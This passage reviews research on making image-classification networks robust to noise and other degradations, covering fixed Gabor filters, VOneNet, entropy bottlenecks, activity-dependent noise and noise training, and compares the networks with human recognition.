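Internal noise and a bottleneck did little to improve recognition of degraded images, but several other changes to networks or their training have helped. Some of these also borrow from biology or add noise inside the network, so they could work by limiting capacity, but in most cases the network's design or the pattern of results suggests a different cause.

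### Fixed edge filters

An ordinary network learns the filters in its first layer. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019), in *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, replaced them with fixed Gabor filters, the standard model of the edge-detecting cells in the primary visual cortex. The weights of a Gabor filter form a patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades towards its borders:

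g = exp(−(u² + γ²v²)/2s²) × cos(2πu/λ + φ)

Here u and v are a pixel's coordinates across and along the stripes, λ is the combined width in pixels of one light and one dark stripe, and φ shifts the stripes sideways. s is the size of the patch, and γ controls how elongated it is. The researchers combined eight angles, four shifts and two elongations to make 64 filters, used them as the first layer of a VGG-16 network, and trained the other layers as usual.

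Their tests measured something narrower than recognition of degraded images. They planted an artificial cue in the CIFAR-10 training images and checked whether networks relied on it instead of the object. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, used three kinds of cue:

- salt-and-pepper noise on 3% to 6% of the pixels, with a different share for each class
- a change in brightness that depended on the class, with a little uniform noise
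- a single pixel whose position and colour depended on the class

Test images contained the right cue, the cue of a different class, or no cue. Ordinary networks correctly classified nearly every image that had the right cue but were close to chance on images with no cue, so they had learned almost nothing about the objects. Dropout, weight decay and batch normalisation didn't change this.

Training first on clean photographs did not stop a network from relying on the pixel either. One network reached almost 90% accuracy on the ten classes after training on unaltered images. After further training on images with the single pixel, it scored 0% when the pixel belonged to a different class. In another experiment, only 90% of the training images contained the pixel. Accuracy on images without it was still about 70%, compared with around 90% for a network trained entirely without the pixel, and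 adding weight decay lowered accuracy further.

With the fixed filters, accuracy was nearly the same whether the cue was right, wrong or absent, as long as λ was at least 4 or 5 pixels, although the brightness cue still had some effect. The filters also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from about 95% to about 70%. Malhotra and colleagues attribute part of this loss to using greyscale images and only one stripe width at a time.

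Limited capacity is a poor explanation for the benefit. A network needs to store only ten positions and colours to use the single-pixel cue, so even one with very little capacity could learn it. Fixing the first layer of VGG-16 also removes fewer than 2,000 adjustable weights out of many millions. The layer isn't narrow either, since its 64 channels output 65,536 numbers for a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels.

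The filters more likely work by making fine details weak compared with edges. With λ = 5 and a middle setting for the patch size, s is about 2 pixels. A striped pattern that matches the filter then excites it about 17 times as strongly as a single pixel of the same contrast. The network could still amplify the weaker signal, but with gradient descent it will tend to learn the stronger one first. Malhotra and colleagues accept that a larger cue that passes easily through the filters would still mislead the network.

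In later work from the same group, *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) tested noise and unfamiliar images more directly. They found that networks with fixed Gabor filters tolerated noise better and were around 20–30% more accurate on new kinds of test image. Tsvetkov and colleagues called the gains in their own constrained networks slight or modest, though the two groups used different test images.

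*A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* compares a detailed simulation of the visual cortex with several convolutional networks. The researchers trained them all on clean handwritten digits, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. The simulation remained much more accurate than the networks. Its internal noise might have explained this, so the researchers also trained the convolutional networks with dropout at various rates. Dropout hardly improved their accuracy on noisy digits, which suggests that the way the simulation represents an image matters more than its noise. But dropout is only one kind of internal noise, and digits are much easier to recognise than photographs.

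### Fixed filters with neural noise

VOneNet, a family of networks introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), combines cortex-like filters with internal noise. Dapello, Marques and colleagues had noticed that networks were more resistant to adversarial images if one of their layers resembled the primary visual cortex of monkeys, so they built a fixed model of this area and placed it in front of an ordinary trainable network.

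*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes how the fixed part processes an image:

1. A bank of Gabor filters covers the image. Their angles, stripe widths and sizes are random draws from distributions measured in real cells.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which respond to an edge in one exact position. The other half imitate complex cells, which tolerate small shifts of the edge.
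3. Each unit adds noise that grows with its activity, as in real neurons.

The filters produce about ten times as many numbers as the image contains, so they aren't a bottleneck. They move in steps of four pixels, which turns a 224 by 224 pixel colour image of about 150,000 numbers into 512 maps of 56 by 56 units, or about 1.6 million numbers.

Removing one part at a time can show whether the noise or the filters cause the benefit. The 2024 paper trained its VOneNets on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of 64 by 64 pixel photographs. With the noise switched off and a model of earlier stages of vision added, it still found an improvement in robustness. A fixed front end can therefore help without internal noise, although the noise may add something in the original design.

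According to a survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), removing a VOneNet's finest filters made it better at recognising blurred images but more vulnerable to attackers who know the network's weights. If the filters helped by limiting capacity, removing some of them should have affected both kinds of robustness similarly. The result makes more sense if each filter keeps information that is useful against some changes and harmful against others. Blur destroys fine detail, so it does less harm to a network that never used that detail.

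*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) gives a stronger reason to doubt that reduced capacity is the cause. It reports tests of VOneNets on 15 kinds of degradation at five strengths and concludes that the benefit depends on how closely the filters match real cells. If reduced capacity were the cause, a fixed layer with unrealistic filters should help equally, because it removes just as many adjustable weights.

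The 2024 survey describes two later extensions of the idea by other researchers. One is a network that combines several models of the visual cortex, each suited to a particular attack or degradation, which suggests that no single set of filters is best for everything. The other is a network trained both to recognise ImageNet photographs and to predict the responses of cells in a monkey's visual cortex. This network relied more on the important parts of an image and less on noise. The training method fixes no weights and adds a task to learn, so it can hardly work by limiting capacity.

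Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) added a model of the stages between the eye and the cortex to the fixed part of VOneNet. They call the resulting designs Early Vision Networks.

### A penalty on information

The conditional entropy bottleneck, which prevented small networks from memorising random labels, limits information much more directly than fixed filters do. Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, tested whether it also helps with degraded images. During training they added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to every activation f(x) in the last hidden layer, along with a penalty whose average value is

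(1/γ) × ½‖f(x) − μ‖²

where μ is a learned average for the image's class, and a smaller γ means stronger compression. The penalty pulls images of one class together until the noise hides most of the differences between them. After training, the experimenters switched the noise off, which left a network of the ordinary kind and size.

Two of the large networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,500 epochs were tested on 15 kinds of image degradation, including noise, blur and bad weather. On average across these kinds, the network with weak compression (γ of about 150) made 61.2% as many errors as a reference network, and the one with strong compression (γ = 1) made 52.0% as many.

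This comparison has some weaknesses. Both networks had an entropy bottleneck, so it doesn't show how much adding one improves the same network. The training images also included changes in brightness and contrast, which are two of the 15 degradations. Fischer and Alemi report a result at γ = 1 but write that networks trained successfully only at γ of about 2.7 or more, so one of these values is probably a misprint.

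Their ImageNet experiments do include networks without the bottleneck. The table shows error rates for a ResNet-50:

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.0% | 71.3% | 68.3% |
| With entropy bottleneck | 22.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% |

The bottleneck improved recognition of noisy and frosted images more than clean ones, so it did more than raise accuracy in general. Data augmentation alone helped more than the bottleneck against Gaussian noise, reducing the error to 59.8%. Adding the bottleneck to networks trained with augmentation improved them further.

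Reduced memorisation may not explain the gain. Fischer's earlier networks failed to memorise random labels when γ was below about 400. Both CIFAR-10 networks were well below that value, yet the one with stronger compression was clearly better on degraded images. If the threshold is similar for the CIFAR-10 networks, neither could have memorised random labels, and something else must explain the difference between them. The threshold might be different, because it comes from smaller networks, simpler images and much shorter training.

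Stronger compression also required larger networks. Fischer and Alemi found that networks with too little capacity stayed at chance when γ was low, and that increasing their capacity let them train again. On ImageNet, the bottleneck raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points in networks of ordinary width trained without augmentation, and by 1.6 to 1.8 points in networks twice as wide trained with augmentation. The best approach was to give the network more capacity while limiting what its final representation contained.

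This may be why an entropy bottleneck succeeds where a narrow early layer fails. A narrow first layer discards information before the network has extracted the features that identify the class. The entropy bottleneck acts on the last hidden layer, which has 2,048 units in a ResNet-50, and mainly penalises differences between images of the same class. The network can use all its earlier layers to separate those differences from the features that identify the class.

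However, a penalty on information doesn't always help. The older variational information bottleneck, which penalises all information about the image, made little difference in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023). The experimenters trained ResNet-18 networks with no augmentation except small shifts of the image, and measured these error rates:

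| Training objective | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, degraded | CIFAR-100, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.71% | 26.1% | 53.7% |
| Variational information bottleneck | 5.47% | 25.4% | 54.3% |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 7.07% | 23.3% | 52.1% |

The nuisance-extended version also models the nuisance, which is the information in an image that is unrelated to its class. It did best on degraded images but worst on clean CIFAR-10 images. The plain bottleneck also limits information but gained almost nothing, so the improvement probably comes from modelling the nuisance. Nobody has established why Fischer and Alemi got better results from a penalty alone. Their version doesn't penalise information about the class, and they used larger networks and mostly stronger augmentation.

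### Noise that grows with activity

Tsvetkov and colleagues added noise of constant strength, whereas the noise in real neurons grows with their firing rate. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, compared several kinds of noise with the formula

variance of the noise = σ²|h|^α

where h is the unit's activation. Constant noise has α = 0, and noise like that of a typical neuron has α = 1. At α = 2, the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the activation.

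The exponent α determines whether a ReLU unit can reduce the effect of its noise by increasing its activations. Making all activations ten times as large multiplies the ratio of signal variance to noise variance by 100 at α = 0 and by 10 at α = 1, but leaves it unchanged at α = 2. Noise that grows with activity can therefore remain effective without a bounded activation function.

Qian and colleagues point out that dropout behaves like noise with α = 2, because switching off a unit changes its output by the full activation. This might help explain why dropout suppressed memorisation better than constant noise did in Arpit and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested this explanation.

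Qian and colleagues tested whether noise makes a network modular, meaning that separate groups of units handle separate parts of a task. Their main task had four input numbers and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. The networks had three hidden layers of 32 units. A modular solution keeps the four inputs apart in every layer, but a network can also mix them and separate them again at the end. The networks found mixed solutions when the noise was constant and became modular when the noise grew with activity.

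A calculation for a network with one hidden layer shows why. If the output layer simply adds up its inputs, noise in the hidden units increases the average squared error by

σ² Σ w²|h|^α

where the sum runs over all connections from a hidden unit with activation h to an output, and w is the weight of the connection. At α = 0, the activations drop out and only the sum of the squared weights remains, which is the same as weight decay. At higher α, the cost also depends on how active each unit is, so the network does better if units respond only to the inputs their outputs need.

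Qian and colleagues also trained networks with several layers, using a similar sum as a penalty and no noise. They then added noise with α = 2 to the activations and compared these networks with others trained with weight decay. Given enough training examples, the networks trained with the new penalty made smaller errors, and this advantage appeared at the same point as the modular structure. They argue that noise harms a mixed network more because it upsets the exact cancellation of the effects of irrelevant inputs, which a modular network doesn't need.

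This mechanism makes the network more robust by changing how it organises the task, which has little to do with limited capacity. Qian and colleagues don't measure how much random data the network can fit.

The task is also very different from recognising photographs. It has four independent inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 strongly related pixel values, and a photograph doesn't divide into parts that each determine one output. The robustness test added noise to the activations, so it doesn't show that such networks would cope with noisy inputs. The number of examples needed for a modular solution grew exponentially with the number of inputs. If image networks needed a similar increase, the method would be impractical without another way to find the modules.

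Networks with bounded units, such as sigmoid or tanh, became less modular than those with ReLU units, because a bounded unit near its limit hardly responds to changes in its input. But in the experiments of Tsvetkov and colleagues, only sigmoid networks benefited from internal noise. The best activation function may depend on the kind of noise, so a comparison on photographs would need to vary both.

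### Training on degraded images

Training on degraded images changes only the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that it works very well for the kind of noise used in training but hardly at all for other kinds. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021) confirmed the benefit, found that it extended somewhat more widely, and tested whether the trained networks resembled people.

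They first compared 20 people with eight networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The task was to sort 800 photographs into 16 classes under two kinds of noise. Gaussian pixel noise changes every pixel independently. The other kind, made by scrambling the structure of an image, has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as a natural scene and looks blotchy. The experimenters varied the strength of the photograph relative to the noise on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only photograph) and found the level at which accuracy reached 50%:

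| | Pixel noise | Blotchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Ordinary networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

A lower value means better recognition. People needed much less of the photograph than the networks did. They also found pixel noise easier than blotchy noise, whereas seven of the eight networks did better with blotchy noise. Jang and colleagues hadn't expected this result for the networks, because averaging over neighbouring pixels should remove much of the pixel noise. Ordinary networks evidently don't do this averaging effectively.

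The researchers then trained a VGG-19 network on noisy photographs. Training at a single noise level improved recognition at that level but reduced accuracy on clean images. Mixing clean and noisy images solved this problem and worked best with the noisy images at a level of 0.2, below the human threshold. At 0.1, the images were too hard to learn from.

A version of the network trained on clean images and both kinds of noise did better than all 20 people on both kinds. Like people, it did better on pixel noise than on blotchy noise. It had the same layers and units as before, so neither its size nor its capacity to memorise can have caused the earlier failure.

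Jang and colleagues also compared networks with people image by image, because a network can become more accurate without becoming more like a person. In a second experiment, 20 people watched 800 photographs slowly emerge from pixel noise and stopped each one as soon as they recognised the object. The noise level at which people recognised an image had a correlation of 0.53 with the level for the noise-trained network, compared with 0.24 for a network trained for equally long on clean images. The parts of a noisy picture that the noise-trained network relied on also overlapped more with those that people used. But when the people were split into two groups, the groups' average levels had a correlation of 0.94, so even the better network missed much of what makes an image hard for people.

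Brain scans of eight people gave a similar result. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network's activations matched the patterns in visual areas better than an ordinary network's did.

The effect of pixel noise grew from layer to layer in the ordinary network but shrank in the noise-trained network, as if each layer removed some of the noise. Jang and colleagues think the noise-trained network learned to combine information over increasingly large areas. Its first layer hardly changed, and its advantage appeared only from about the fourth layer. A network can therefore become robust to noise without special filters in its first layer, although fixed filters may achieve something similar in a different way.

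Training on one of the two kinds of noise didn't help with the other. But networks trained on Gaussian pixel noise also became much better at recognising photographs with salt-and-pepper noise. Geirhos and colleagues had found no such improvement after training on uniform noise. The difference may be due to the training, since Jang and colleagues started with a network that already recognised clean photographs and included some clean photographs in the further training, but neither group tested this explanation.

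Training on blotchy noise improved recognition of images that contained only fine detail but made recognition of blurred images somewhat worse. A network trained on both kinds of noise kept this improvement and was no worse on blurred images than an ordinary network.

A final test used 102 real photographs of vehicles in rain, snow or fog and 102 in clear conditions. The noise-trained network performed as well as an ordinary one in clear conditions and better in bad weather, especially when the weather hid much of the vehicle. This is modest evidence that training with artificial noise can prepare a network for real conditions.

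Jang and colleagues suggest that people may also learn to recognise noisy images. Children improve considerably at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of three and five, and adults get better with practice at telling faces apart in noise. The 2025 training method modelled on the development of human sight is based on a similar idea, and it also does not limit the network's capacity.

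*Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks* mentions longer training and lower accuracy on clean images among the drawbacks of methods such as training on noisy images. Jang and colleagues largely avoided the loss of accuracy by mixing in clean images, but someone still has to choose which degradations to include.

### The remaining gap between people and networks

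Whether people still recognise degraded images better than networks depends on the network. The best networks had overtaken people on most of the older tests by 2021, and by 2025 had at least matched them on Li and colleagues' artificial distortions. But in 2025 Piper and colleagues still described ordinary convolutional networks as more vulnerable than biological vision to many image changes.

Judging by the 2021 comparison, training data narrowed the gap more than network design did. But larger datasets also contain more degraded images, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the number of images or their variety mattered.

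Jang and colleagues showed that more varied training images can be enough to improve recognition of noisy images. They added noise to training photographs of only 16 classes without changing the network's design, and the network went from worse than people to better than everyone tested. Exposure to degraded images during training can't fully explain the results of Li and colleagues, because their distortions are rare in web images. Networks trained on larger and more varied collections may learn features that remain useful even under unfamiliar distortions, or the size of the best networks may contribute. An experiment that separately varied the number of training images, the share of degraded ones and the size of the network would help to distinguish these explanations.

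More accurate networks still differ from people in which images are hard for them, both in the 2021 comparison and after the noise training by Jang and colleagues.
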